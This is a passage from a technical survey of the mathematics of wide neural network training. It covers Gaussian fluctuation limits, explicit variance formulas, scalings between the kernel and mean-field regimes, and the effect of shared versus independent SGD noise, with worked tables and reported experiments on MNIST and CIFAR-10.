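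The Gaussian limit can be derived by comparing the trained network with a second network, whose neurons are sampled from the infinitely wide one and whose weights follow the infinite-width dynamics. This sampled network deviates from the limit only because of sampling, and its deviation, multiplied by √N, becomes Gaussian as the width N grows. Each layer adds sampling variance and passes on some of the variance from the layers below. The remaining difference between the two networks follows a system of linear differential equations that couples all the layers. Together, these two parts give a Gaussian limit for √N times the deviation of the trained network's output.

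The theorem includes a convergence rate, which the results for shallow networks lack. The moments of the output fluctuation approach their Gaussian values with an error of about N^(−1/8). This guarantee is weak, since a hundredfold increase in width divides the bound by only 1.8.

The variance again falls to zero if the limit converges to a global optimum fast enough. For squared error, the condition requires the excess loss to fall faster than about t^(−6), compared with t^(−4) for one hidden layer. However, the result covers any data distribution and some non-convex losses. If the network starts at a global optimum, the variance never increases.

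Pham and Nguyen trained three-layer networks with 50, 100, 200 and 400 neurons per hidden layer on 100 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 and 4 from 5 and 9. After 1,000 iterations, the histograms of the rescaled output deviation on a test image agreed across widths. The variance of the deviation fell during training, mostly after the networks reached a global optimum at about 10,000 iterations. It did not fall this way in the sampled networks, so the fall came from how training responds to the deviations.

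### An explicit formula for the variance

To use the Gaussian correction as an error bar, one needs its variance. Solving the equation for η forwards would mean tracking the covariance between every pair of positions in parameter space. Descours and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the quantity of interest. For a given final time t and function φ, they solve the following equation for f(s, θ), starting from f(t, θ) = φ(θ) and going back to s = 0:

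∂_s f + α E[(y − g_s(x)) ∇f·∇ψ(θ, x) − ⟨∇f·∇ψ(·, x)⟩_s ψ(θ, x)] = 0.

One can read f(s, θ) as the influence that a small surplus of neurons at θ at time s has on the average of φ at time t. Those neurons move, which the term with y − g_s(x) takes into account. They also change the output and thereby the movement of all the others, which accounts for the last term. The equation exactly cancels the drift of η, and this leaves

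Var⟨φ, η_t⟩ = Var f(0, θ_0) + α² ∫₀ᵗ Var[(y − g_s(x)) ⟨∇f(s)·∇ψ(·, x)⟩_s] ds.

The first variance, taken over a random starting neuron θ_0, is the contribution of the initial draw. The integral is the contribution of the sampling noise. With mini-batches, the integral is divided by the batch size.

In the worked example, the backward solution for the output at t = 1 is f(0, θ) = 0.126 cw + 0.092 (c² + w²). Its variance under the initial distribution is 0.050, whose square root is the spread of 0.224 found above. With noisy targets, the integral is 0.056, slightly more than the initial draw contributes.

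### A one-dimensional test and the comparison with ensembles

Descours and colleagues propose their formula as a replacement for deep ensembles, which estimate the same variance from the spread of independently trained networks.

They tested the formula on the target y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Each neuron computed tanh(wx + b), with the output weights fixed at 1. As a reference, they trained 20,000 networks of 2,000 neurons, each for 20,000 steps with batches of 20 examples. This determined the variance at 200 inputs to within 1%.

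To evaluate the formula, they used the recorded training path of one network with 10,000 neurons instead of solving the mean-field equation. They then solved the backward equation on a grid of (w, b) values with a spacing of 0.02, at 25 inputs. They repeated the whole calculation with 16 different wide networks to see how much this substitution mattered.

The calculated variance reproduced the shape of the reference curve, and the 16 repetitions differed only moderately. The authors call the agreement qualitative and attribute the remaining discrepancies mainly to the random path of the wide network, which a numerical solution of the mean-field equation would avoid.

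The method is not yet faster than an ordinary ensemble. The paper estimates, ignoring constant factors, that training one of the reference networks takes about 8 × 10^8 operations, while one backward solution takes about 10^9 operations per grid point. Each input x requires a separate solution, and even a square of side 1 in the (w, b) plane has 2,500 grid points at this spacing. Training an ensemble of ten networks takes far fewer operations, although its estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 47%.

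The grid also grows exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron. With 100 points per parameter, a neuron with two parameters needs 10,000 grid points, and a neuron with ten needs 10^20. The paper lists solvers for higher dimensions as future work.

The variance measures how much the predictions depend on the random initial weights and the sample order, not how wrong they are. If the limiting network makes a large error at some input, all wide networks make nearly the same error there, and the formula gives a small error bar.

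### Nonlinear quantities

The output is a plain average over the neurons, but many quantities of interest, such as the loss, are not. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extend the central limit theorem to any finite set of quantities Φ(μ) that depend differentiably on the measure. They use the delta method, a standard technique in statistics. Since the fluctuation is small, one can replace Φ near μ_t by its linear approximation, so

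√N (Φ(μ_t^N) − Φ(μ_t)) converges in distribution to DΦ(μ_t) η_t,

where DΦ is the derivative of Φ. The limit is Gaussian because it is linear in η. If the derivative is the average of a smooth bounded function φ, the backward equation gives the variance.

The derivative of the loss ½E(y − g(x))² is the average of φ(θ) = −E[(y − g_t(x)) ψ(θ, x)]. The function φ equals −v, where v(θ) is the function whose slope drives the neurons in the mean-field equation. In the worked example with exact targets, the loss at t = 1 is 0.00436, and its standard deviation for 10,000 neurons is 0.00021.

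When the limit reaches a global minimum, this derivative is zero and so is the Gaussian limit. The remaining fluctuation of the loss is of order 1/N and comes from the square of the output's fluctuation. It is therefore never negative and not Gaussian.

Descours and Lacour apply the theorem to a network that learns a temperature field from measurements. In the heat equation, the rate of change of temperature equals the material's thermal diffusivity times the Laplacian, a sum of second spatial derivatives. Fitting this equation to the trained network by least squares gives an estimate of the diffusivity. The estimate is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the measure, and by the theorem its fluctuation is Gaussian as long as the Laplacian of the limiting network is not zero everywhere.

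Under a regularity condition, a set of measured quantities locally determines another quantity exactly when every small change in the neurons that preserves the measurements also preserves the other quantity.

### Smoothness, fresh samples and finite time

The proofs need far smoother activations than practitioners use. The limit of η is too irregular to be an ordinary measure, and only its averages against very smooth functions are defined. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use functions with at least 3⌈(d + 1)/2⌉ + 7 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ten inputs, this is 25 derivatives, while ReLU has no derivative at zero. The same restriction excludes quantities such as the fraction of neurons with a positive output weight, because it jumps when a weight changes sign.

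Sirignano and Spiliopoulos allow the output weights to be trained because the parameters start bounded and stay bounded over any fixed training time. For their variance formula, Descours and colleagues assume that a neuron's whole contribution is bounded for all parameter values, which they say they do for convenience. A contribution cσ(w·x) with a trained c does not satisfy this assumption, and they keep the output weights fixed in their experiment.

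All the results with sampling noise assume that examples are drawn independently. This most naturally describes a single pass over a large stream of data, as in the one-dimensional test, where each network used 400,000 fresh examples. Drawing with replacement from a fixed dataset also satisfies the assumption, but the limit then describes training on that dataset only. In practice, programs usually shuffle the dataset and go through it repeatedly, so the examples within a pass are not independent. With M examples in the dataset, the sampling errors cancel to leading order over each full pass. The remaining error after Nt steps is only of order M/N, so for a fixed dataset this noise should disappear from the Gaussian limit.

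In all these theorems, N goes to infinity before t, including the long-time results of Chen and colleagues and of Pham and Nguyen, which describe the late behaviour of the limiting Gaussian process. In a network of fixed width, the Gaussian part of the output's fluctuation can become smaller than the neglected terms of order 1/N once training has lasted for a time of order log N, and the central limit theorem then no longer determines the size of the deviation.

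## Scalings between the square root of width and width

At γ = 1/2, an infinitely wide network has a random output and its features stay fixed during training, while at γ = 1 the output is deterministic and the features change. Yu and Spiliopoulos prove that for every γ strictly between these values, the output converges to a deterministic limit but the features stay fixed.

Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, both layers trained, and a fixed dataset. The activation must be bounded and infinitely differentiable, and the starting output weights must have mean zero and lie in a bounded range. Training takes Nt steps with the learning rate α/N^(2−2γ), which follows the rule derived above for fixed random features. As N grows, the outputs on the training set converge in probability to the solution of

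dh_t = A(Y − h_t) dt, with h_0 = 0,

and the empirical measure stays at μ₀. The matrix A is the same as at γ = 1/2, so h_t = (I − e^(−At))Y, the curve that one gets at γ = 1/2 by averaging over initialisations.

This limit can describe real networks poorly, because convergence to it is slow near both ends of the range. At γ = 0.6, the spread of the initial output falls only as N^(−0.1), so halving it requires about 1,000 times as many neurons. At γ = 0.9, the movement of the neurons falls equally slowly. Describing a finite network therefore requires the corrections to the limit.

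### A Gaussian and a deterministic correction

The Gaussian correction comes from the initial output, which is approximately N^(−(γ−1/2)) G, where G is the random initial output at γ = 1/2. Training shrinks this correction by the factor e^(−At), as it does when γ = 1/2.

The deterministic correction comes from the movement of the neurons. One step changes a neuron's parameters by the learning rate times N^(−γ), or about N^(−(2−γ)), and Nt steps change them by about N^(−(1−γ)). The tangent kernel is an average over the neurons, so it shifts by the same order. The law of large numbers makes this shift nearly identical in every run. If N^(−(1−γ)) A₁(t) is the shift in the matrix A, the output changes by N^(−(1−γ)) Q₁, where

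dQ₁/dt = A₁(t)(Y − h_t) − AQ₁, with Q₁ = 0 at the start.

The first term is the extra progress (or delay) caused by the shifted kernel. The second term arises because an output ahead of the limit has a smaller error left, so it slows down.

The random choice of examples and the deviation of the initial kernel from its expected value each add another error of order 1/√N. Both errors are smaller than the Gaussian correction for any γ below 1. At γ = 1 all three are of the same order, so the fluctuations there have several sources.

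The product of N^(−(γ−1/2)) and N^(−(1−γ)) is 1/√N for every γ, so at a fixed width, changing γ to halve one power doubles the other.

### The thresholds at 3/4 and 5/6

The deterministic correction is the larger of the two if 1 − γ is less than γ − 1/2, that is, if γ is above 3/4. The shifted kernel also changes how the neurons move afterwards, which causes a further correction of order N^(−2(1−γ)), and so on. The j-th deterministic correction is larger than the Gaussian one if j(1 − γ) is less than γ − 1/2, or

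γ > (2j + 1)/(2j + 2).

This gives 3/4 for the first correction, 5/6 for the second, 7/8 for the third and 9/10 for the fourth. Between two neighbouring thresholds, the output of a wide network is approximately

h_t + N^(−(1−γ)) Q₁ + … + N^(−j(1−γ)) Q_j + N^(−(γ−1/2)) e^(−At) G,

where j is the number of thresholds below γ. Exactly at a threshold, a deterministic correction and the Gaussian one have the same order, and together they form a Gaussian with a non-zero mean.

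Yu and Spiliopoulos prove the expansion up to and including γ = 5/6. Above 5/6, they prove the first two deterministic corrections and derive the later ones formally, by assuming that the output and the empirical measure have expansions in powers of N^(−(1−γ)) and matching terms of equal order. They state that induction could make this derivation rigorous. As γ approaches 1, the number of relevant terms grows without bound, and all of them approach order one. They find heuristically that the expansion then becomes the mean-field equation.

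The prefactor 1/N^γ equals N^(1−γ)/N, so the network is a 1/N network with its output multiplied by N^(1−γ). Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari studied the same construction with a large constant in place of N^(1−γ). The deterministic corrections form a series in the inverse of the multiplier.

The first correction often vanishes. Reversing the signs of the factor and of all output weights leaves the network unchanged. If the initial output weights have a symmetric distribution, the series therefore stays the same when the factor changes sign, so it contains only even powers. In the formula for Q₁, the correction vanishes because it contains the mean of c³ as a factor, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. For symmetric weights, the usual choice, the leading deterministic correction is thus of order N^(−2(1−γ)), and it overtakes the Gaussian one at γ = 5/6 instead of 3/4.

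If A is positive definite, all the proved corrections decay exponentially on the training set as t grows. Yu and Spiliopoulos call the deterministic corrections "bias" and conclude that, to leading order, bias and variance do not trade off, since both fall as the width and the training time increase. But they also note that at a fixed width and time, raising γ lowers the variance and raises the bias. This bias is the distance from the kernel regime's curve h_t, not from the correct answers, so a larger bias may be an improvement.

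### Ten thousand neurons

The following table gives the sizes of the powers of N for 10,000 neurons.

| γ | Gaussian correction, N^(−(γ−1/2)) | First deterministic correction, N^(−(1−γ)) | Second deterministic correction, N^(−2(1−γ)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.158 |

At γ = 0.6 the Gaussian correction is 16 times the first deterministic one, while at γ = 0.8 the deterministic correction is 2.5 times the Gaussian one. These ratios leave out each correction's constant factor, which depends on the data, the activation and the training time.

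The network from the previous two sections, in which each neuron contributes cw and the target is 1, shows how much the constants matter. With the factor N^(1−γ), its limiting equation becomes

dg/dt = 2(1 − g)√(1 + g²/N^(2(1−γ))).

Only even powers of N^(1−γ) appear, as expected for symmetric weights. With 10,000 neurons, the corrections at t = 1 to the limiting output of 0.865 are:

| γ | Spread from the initial output | Shift from the moving kernel | Growth of the kernel by the end of training |
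| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.054 | below 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 0.0085 | 0.0013 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.0034 | 0.008 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.042 | 41% |

The first deterministic correction is zero here, so at γ = 0.8 the powers to compare are 0.063 for the Gaussian correction and 0.025 for the second deterministic correction. The ratio of these powers is 2.5, but the random spread is more than six times the deterministic shift. At γ = 0.9, the kernel grows visibly, although it would stay fixed in an infinitely wide network.

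### Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To compare the scalings, Yu and Spiliopoulos trained networks with 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 hidden neurons at γ = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. On MNIST they used one hidden layer and tried both cross-entropy loss and squared error. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, they used eight convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by a fully connected layer.

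Test accuracy rose with γ in all three studies and was highest at γ = 1. On MNIST, every scaling eventually reached reasonably high accuracy, and the differences between scalings grew with width. On CIFAR-10, the differences did not clearly depend on width. Training accuracy showed the same pattern as test accuracy.

With 3,000 neurons, raising γ from 1/2 to 1 reduces the scale of the initial output from 1 to 0.018 and increases the scale of the neurons' movement from 0.018 to 1. The experiments therefore don't show whether accuracy improved because the output became less random or because the features moved more.

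The learning rate also varied with γ, as 1/N^(2−2γ). For 3,000 neurons this is 0.00033 at γ = 1/2 and 1 at γ = 1. The formula gives every scaling the same initial training speed in the kernel regime, so the comparison is fairer than one with a single learning rate. But the constant in front was always 1, and tuning it separately for each scaling might help some more than others. A growing kernel also speeds up training at larger γ, as in the worked example. The higher training accuracy is consistent with this, so part of the improvement may come from faster fitting rather than better generalisation.

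Training time is the number of steps divided by N, so when all networks train for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), wider ones cover less training time. At γ = 1/2, wider networks therefore keep more of their random initial output, which could explain why the scalings differed more on MNIST at larger widths.

Subtracting the initial output from a network at γ = 1/2 could separate the first two explanations, because it removes the Gaussian correction and leaves the features almost fixed. If accuracy stayed below that of the γ = 1 network with equally well-tuned learning rates, feature movement would be the more likely cause of the gap.

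The two explanations are not fully independent, though. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, keep the 1/N scaling and vary the strength of feature learning through a separate constant. They show that in networks with one hidden layer, stronger feature learning can itself reduce the variance of the final kernel and predictions. They also observed less variance with stronger feature learning in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Feature learning may therefore be one reason outputs differ less between runs.

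### The outer layer of a deeper network

A network with two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, can have a different scaling exponent for each layer. Each neuron in the second hidden layer receives a sum over the N₁ neurons of the first, divided by N₁^γ₁. The output is a sum over the N₂ neurons of the second, divided by N₂^γ₂. In *Normalization effects on deep neural networks*, Yu and Spiliopoulos (2022) let N₂ go to infinity while N₁ stays fixed.

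They obtain the same expansion in powers of N₂, with the same thresholds at γ₂ = 3/4 and 5/6. The exponent γ₁ does not affect these powers. It enters only through the inputs to the activation function, and a bounded activation limits its effect.

Because N₁ stays fixed, the law of large numbers doesn't apply to the first layer. The limiting kernel depends on the random starting weights of those N₁ neurons, so runs have the same limit only if they share those weights. The paper predicts that this dependence averages out as N₁ grows, but leaves the proof to future work.

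Each layer needs its own learning rate, because a single rate for all layers makes the output vanish or diverge. The rates below are for widths of 100 and a constant of 1.

| Weights | Learning rate | γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2 | γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input to first hidden layer | N₁^(2γ₁−1) / N₂^(3−2γ₂) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| First to second hidden layer | N₁^(2γ₁−1) / N₂^(2−2γ₂) | 0.01 | 100 |
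| Second hidden layer to output | 1 / N₂^(2−2γ₂) | 0.01 | 1 |

Yu and Spiliopoulos tested these rules on MNIST with widths of 100, batches of 20 images and 1,000 epochs. For every value of γ₁, test accuracy rose with γ₂. It was highest when both exponents were 1, but γ₁ mattered less once γ₂ was 1. Networks with three hidden layers behaved the same way, and the exponent of the outermost layer again had the largest effect. In networks with two hidden layers of different widths, accuracy was better when the outer layer was wider.

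The theory only partly explains this pattern. An epoch of 3,000 steps at a width of 100 corresponds to a training time of 30, so 1,000 epochs correspond to 30,000. The theorem holds the training time fixed as the width grows, so it gives little information about training this long in networks this narrow.

It is also uncertain whether γ = 1 in every layer remains the best choice at larger widths. With mean-zero starting weights, the signal reaching the second hidden layer shrinks as N₁^(1/2−γ₁). At γ₁ = 1, the reduction is only a factor of 10 for a width of 100, but it grows as the network widens. Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, finds that with three or more hidden layers and mean-zero weights, gradient descent under mean-field scaling has only a trivial limit.

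### Uncountably many scalings, thirteen limits

Yu and Spiliopoulos tie the learning rate to γ. If the two can vary independently, many more scalings are possible. *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (Golikov, 2020) classifies these scalings for networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Training uses the cross-entropy loss and a number of steps that does not grow with N.

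If the learning rate grows as N^ρ, each pair (γ, ρ) defines one scaling. Golikov calls a scaling dynamically stable if, after some initial steps, each further step changes the output by an amount comparable to the output itself. The definition allows the output to vanish or diverge as the network widens, because only the output's sign determines the class. Stability requires ρ − γ to lie between −1/2 and 0. One step moves each neuron by about N^(ρ−γ), so the movement per step must be at least of order 1/√N and at most of order one.

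The stable scalings form a band in the (γ, ρ) plane, which contains uncountably many points. Four lines divide it, and each stands for a property of a limit:

- The initial output is finite and not zero if γ = 1/2.
- The learning rate times the initial kernel is finite and not zero if ρ = 2γ − 1.
- This product has the same order as the initial output if ρ = γ − 1/2.
- The kernel changes noticeably in the first step if ρ = γ.

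The last two lines are the edges of the band. The four lines cut the band into three areas, seven line segments or rays, and three points. All scalings in the same piece have the same limit, so there are only 13 different limits.

The scalings of Yu and Spiliopoulos lie on the line ρ = 2γ − 1, the learning-rate rule for a constant number of steps. The kernel regime at γ = 1/2 and the mean-field limit at γ = 1 are the ends of a segment of this line. All points between them share one limit, in which the output starts at zero and the kernel stays fixed. This agrees with Yu and Spiliopoulos's theorem, even though the loss and the number of steps differ.

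Golikov had already found this segment by splitting the output into sums, one from the initial weights and others from the changes in each layer. The initial weights have random signs, so at γ = 3/4 their contribution to the output scales as N^(1/2) × N^(−3/4) = N^(−1/4) and vanishes as N grows. The changes in the output weights have a common direction, so their contribution scales as N × N^(−1/4) × N^(−3/4) = 1. These rules for combining powers are heuristic, but Golikov checked the predicted exponents numerically.

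A typical finite network has all four properties, in the sense that its initial output, its kernel and the changes in its kernel are all of moderate size. No point in the band lies on all four lines. The three points where lines cross come closest:

| Limit | γ | ρ | Initial output | Initial kernel × learning rate | Kernel moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel regime | 1/2 | 0 | Gaussian | finite | no |
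| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | zero | finite | yes |
| "Sym-default" | 1/2 | 1/2 | Gaussian | diverges | yes |

In the third limit, the output diverges after the first step. Training can continue because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss stays finite and depends only on whether the sign of the output is correct. Golikov shows that the common practice of using output weights of variance 1/N and constant learning rates leads to almost the same limit.

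### Moving features with a random output

To combine all four properties, one has to go beyond powers of N. Golikov adds the missing initial output back to the mean-field network. Take a reference network of width N*, let S_t(x) be the undivided sum over the neurons of a network of width N at time t, and let r = N/N*. The modified output is

g_t(x) = S_t(x)/r + (1/√r − 1/r) S_0(x).

At initialization, the two terms add up to S_0(x)/√r, which is the Gaussian initial output of a network with central-limit scaling. Training changes only the first term, which has mean-field scaling, so the features change. At N = N*, the added term is zero, so the network is the reference network. Golikov calls the limit for large N the initialisation-corrected mean-field limit.

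The output of an infinitely wide network can therefore be random while its features move. The random initial function is part of the error that drives all the neurons, so the whole population evolves differently from run to run. This distinguishes the corrected limit from the kernel regime and the ordinary mean-field limit, in which the empirical measure is deterministic. The equation for the output in the corrected limit is nonlinear, so an output that starts as Gaussian generally does not stay Gaussian.

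Golikov compared the limits with a network of 128 neurons trained to distinguish the first two classes of CIFAR-10. For each test image, Golikov fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of ten runs and measured how far each limit's Gaussian was from the reference network's. The kernel regime matched the reference well only for about the first 20 steps. The mean-field limit was far off at first, because its output starts at zero, but it was closer than the kernel regime after about 80 steps. The corrected limit stayed close throughout and was the best match overall. This is consistent with a network of this size having both a sizeable random initial output and features that change during training. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of a variance, and the test covers a single task and reference width.

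## Large steps and added noise

In the results so far, sampling noise vanishes from the limit at γ = 1 because training takes about N tiny steps. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi (2022) point out in *Conservative SPDEs as Fluctuating Mean Field Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that in practice networks are very wide but learning rates are only moderately small. With larger steps, training averages over fewer of them, so the choice of examples can keep training random at any width. Unlike sampling noise, noise that a practitioner adds to each neuron separately also averages out across neurons.

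### How sampling noise accumulates

Let a training step on a pair (x, y) move each neuron by

ε (y − g(x)) ∇ψ(θ, x), with ε = αN^(b−1).

The step exponent b is 0 in the sections above. At b = 1, the step size ε does not depend on the width. We measure training time t as the step size times the number of steps, so reaching time t takes t/ε steps, which is of order N^(1−b).

In each step, a neuron's movement differs from its average over the data by a random amount of order ε, which has a variance of order ε². The errors of different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to

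ε² × t/ε = εt = αtN^(b−1).

For 10,000 neurons, α = 1 and t = 1, this gives the following orders of magnitude.

| b | Movement per step | Number of steps | Accumulated sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For every b below 1, the error goes to zero as N grows, but slowly if b is close to 1. At b = 0.75, halving the error takes 256 times as many neurons. At b = 1, the error does not depend on width.

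### Two limits for a single neuron

De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, prove a limit theorem for each of the two regimes. They write β for the exponent b. Their network averages N neurons with fixed output weights and is trained on batches of B examples. They assume that each neuron's contribution is bounded and has three bounded derivatives.

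They don't analyse stochastic gradient descent itself but a continuous-time model of it, in which neuron i follows

dθ_i = ∇v(θ_i) dt + √(ε/B) Σ^(1/2) dW_i.

Here ∇v is the average direction of movement, as in the mean-field equation, but computed from the current finite network. Σ is the covariance of the movement that a single random example causes. Each neuron i has its own Brownian motion W_i, the continuous-time version of a random walk.

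For b below 1, the noise disappears and each neuron follows the deterministic flow of the mean-field limit from its random starting point. The theorem compares a neuron with a copy that follows this flow exactly. The mean square of their largest distance up to time T is at most

C (N^(−(1−b))/B + 1/N).

The first term agrees with the variance calculation above. At b = 0.75, making the network 100 times wider reduces this term by a factor of only 3.2. The constant C does not depend on N, but in the proof it grows exponentially with T².

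At b = 1, the noise remains. Each neuron's limit is a diffusion,

dθ = ∇v(θ) dt + √(α/B) Σ^(1/2) dW,

where v now comes from the distribution of θ itself. The mean-square distance from this limit is at most C/N. A neuron's path is therefore random even if one knows its starting point. Propagation of chaos still holds, and the empirical measure converges to a deterministic limit. If α goes to zero or the batch size to infinity, the diffusion turns back into the deterministic flow.

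The noise also spreads the neurons out. If Σ were the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere, the population would follow gradient descent on the loss plus a term that favours spread-out distributions. De Bortoli and colleagues therefore describe large steps as a form of implicit regularisation.

### One sample for all neurons

The independent Brownian motions are an assumption of the model. In actual stochastic gradient descent, all neurons share the same example or batch at each step, so adding neurons does not average out the error.

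The two kinds of noise give different limits even in a simple case. Each neuron contributes only its output weight c_i, so the output g is the average of the c_i. All c_i start at zero. Each step uses a target y, equal to 1 plus a new random error with standard deviation 0.2, and the step size is 0.1 at every width. Stochastic gradient descent adds the same number, 0.1(y − g), to every c_i, so all the neurons stay equal. In the model with separate noise, each neuron moves by 0.1(1 − g) plus its own random error of the same size. The table gives the standard deviations between runs, with the output measured after 100 steps.

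| | One sample for all neurons | Separate noise for each neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output, 100 neurons | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| Output, 10,000 neurons | 0.046 | 0.00046 |
| One neuron after 100 steps | 0.046 | 0.20 |
| One neuron after 1,000 steps | 0.046 | 0.63 |

The network's output stays random at any width when all neurons share a sample, but becomes deterministic as the width grows when each neuron has separate noise. A model with separate noise also describes individual neurons incorrectly. Training corrects only errors that appear in the output, where separate errors mostly cancel, so individual neurons can drift. The error from a shared sample does appear in the output, and later steps correct it.

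The theorem for b = 1 is therefore correct for the diffusion model but does not extend to stochastic gradient descent. For b below 1, the deterministic limit holds with either kind of noise, because the bounds of Mei and colleagues for actual stochastic gradient descent hold for any step size that shrinks fast enough as the network widens. The size of the deviations from this limit still depends on the kind of noise. At b = 0, separate noise would make individual neurons deviate by about 1/√N but their average by only 1/N, and the Gaussian correction would lack its sampling part.

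### Equations that keep the shared noise

When the step size is fixed and N goes to infinity, only the randomness from initialization averages out. Given the sequence of examples, the neurons are independent in the limit and their distribution evolves deterministically. The limit of the empirical measure is still random because it depends on that sequence.

Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi describe this random measure by a stochastic mean-field equation, which Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden had earlier suggested informally. For the average of a smooth function φ over the neurons, it reads

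d⟨φ⟩_t = ⟨∇φ·∇v⟩_t dt + (ε/2) ⟨tr(Σ∇²φ)⟩_t dt + √ε dM_t(φ).

- The first term is the mean-field equation.
- The second is the spreading that the noise causes, where ∇²φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
- M is the shared noise. Its variance has the same formula as that of the sampling noise in the equation for the Gaussian fluctuations, without the factor α², but the averages in it are over the current random population instead of the deterministic limit.

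For batches of B examples, ε/B replaces ε. Without the last term, this is the equation for the population in De Bortoli and colleagues' diffusion. The solution is not Gaussian in general, because the size of the shared noise depends on the random population.

The noise must come from the training examples, with each neuron reacting to it through its own gradient. Giving all neurons one common Brownian motion would not be enough. Suppose a random example moves a parameter z by ζz, where ζ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The movement has standard deviation |z|, so the usual approximation uses the noise |z| dW. This gives the right distribution for a single starting point. But an example with ζ = 1 moves neurons at 1 and −1 in opposite directions, while |z| dW moves them in the same direction. *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess,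 Kassing and Konarovskyi, 2023) proves that noise attached to the examples gives the right joint distribution for several starting points, up to a small error.

For a fixed step size, the 2022 paper proves that the empirical measure of N neurons converges to the solution of the stochastic mean-field equation. The finite network is again a continuous-time model, but with the correct correlations between neurons. The mean-square Wasserstein-2 distance between the two measures is at most a constant times its initial value. If a neuron has D > 4 parameters and μ₀ has a density, this initial value falls only as N^(−2/D), more slowly than the 1/N stated in the paper. Averages of a fixed smooth function over the N initial neurons still deviate from their expected values by only about 1/√N.

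If the step size ε then goes to zero, the solution approaches the deterministic mean-field limit, with a squared distance of order ε. For ε = αN^(b−1), the squared distance is of order N^(b−1), the same power as in the variance count, though the noise is now shared. The two limits can be taken in either order.

The paper's central limit theorem covers step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/N. For b between 0 and 1, the shared noise makes averages over the population deviate by about N^(−(1−b)/2), while the initial draw makes them deviate by about N^(−1/2). With 10,000 neurons and b = 0.5, these deviations are about 0.1 and 0.01. The Gaussian correction therefore comes only from the choice of examples in this range, and the initial draw contributes at the same order only when b = 0.

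The stochastic equation is useful even when a deterministic limit exists. For ε = 1/N and one example per step, its solution differs from the distribution of the trained population by less than order 1/√N, while the deterministic equation's solution differs by exactly that order.

The diffusion of De Bortoli and colleagues and the stochastic mean-field equation both treat time as continuous, but at b = 1 the steps do not shrink as the network widens. The 2023 paper by Gess and colleagues bounds the error this causes for discrete steps. It adds correction terms of order ε to the average movement. Over a fixed training time, the expected value of any sufficiently smooth function of the population then differs from that of a wide enough network by at most Cε², where C does not depend on the step size. Without the corrections, the error is of order ε. The theorem requires the contributions ψ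 to have several bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

### What the experiments can distinguish

De Bortoli and colleagues tested the two regimes on MNIST with ReLU networks of a million neurons, batches of 100 images and a training time of 100. They started all of a network's weights at one fixed value, so only the choice of examples could make runs differ, and plotted one weight from each of seven runs. The seven values coincided at b = 0.75 but differed at b = 1.

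The experiment supports the claim that sampling noise survives at b = 1. Noise should also be present at b = 0.75, but by the variance count, its standard deviation with a million neurons is about 18% of that at b = 1.

The result at b = 1 fits noise shared by all neurons better than it fits the theorem. Two neurons with the same input and output weights receive the same update from every example, so they stay identical. If all the weights of each layer start at the same value, a network of a million neurons behaves like a network with one neuron, and all its neurons sit at a single point. Seven runs with seven different values therefore give seven different empirical measures. If each neuron had its own Brownian motion, the neurons would spread out from their common starting point, and the cloud would be nearly the same in every run.

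In the other experiments, the weights start at random values between −0.04 and 0.04. As N grew, the histograms of one input weight across all neurons settled at b = 0.5 and b = 0.75, and also at b = 1, where they had a different shape. A deterministic empirical measure would explain this, but so would shared noise that batches of 100 images had made too small to see. Repeating the training at b = 1 many times at several widths, and measuring how much the output varies between runs, could distinguish the two explanations. The variation would level off as N grows if the noise is shared, but fall as 1/√N if it is separate.

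On CIFAR-10, they compared the accuracy of the two regimes with α = 0.1 and a training time of 10,000.

| Neurons | Test accuracy, b = 0.75 | Test accuracy, b = 1 | Training accuracy, b = 0.75 | Training accuracy, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 10,000 | 56.0% | 56.5% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 50,000 | 56.7% | 57.7% | 100% | 99% |

De Bortoli and colleagues conclude that the larger steps have a regularising effect, which is consistent with the lower training accuracy at b = 1. But the advantage on test images is small. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.5 percentage points, and the three comparisons use the same images. The networks also took 100,000 steps at b = 1 but between 840,000 and 1.5 million at b = 0.75. Equal training times are the right comparison for the theory, but we can't tell from these results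 whether the advantage came from the noise itself or some other effect of large steps.

### Independent noise added on purpose

Each neuron does get separate noise if a practitioner adds it, for example to help training escape saddle points. Descours and colleagues add noise of size N^(−β) at each step and use training steps of size α/N, as at b = 0. Here t is now the number of training steps divided by N.

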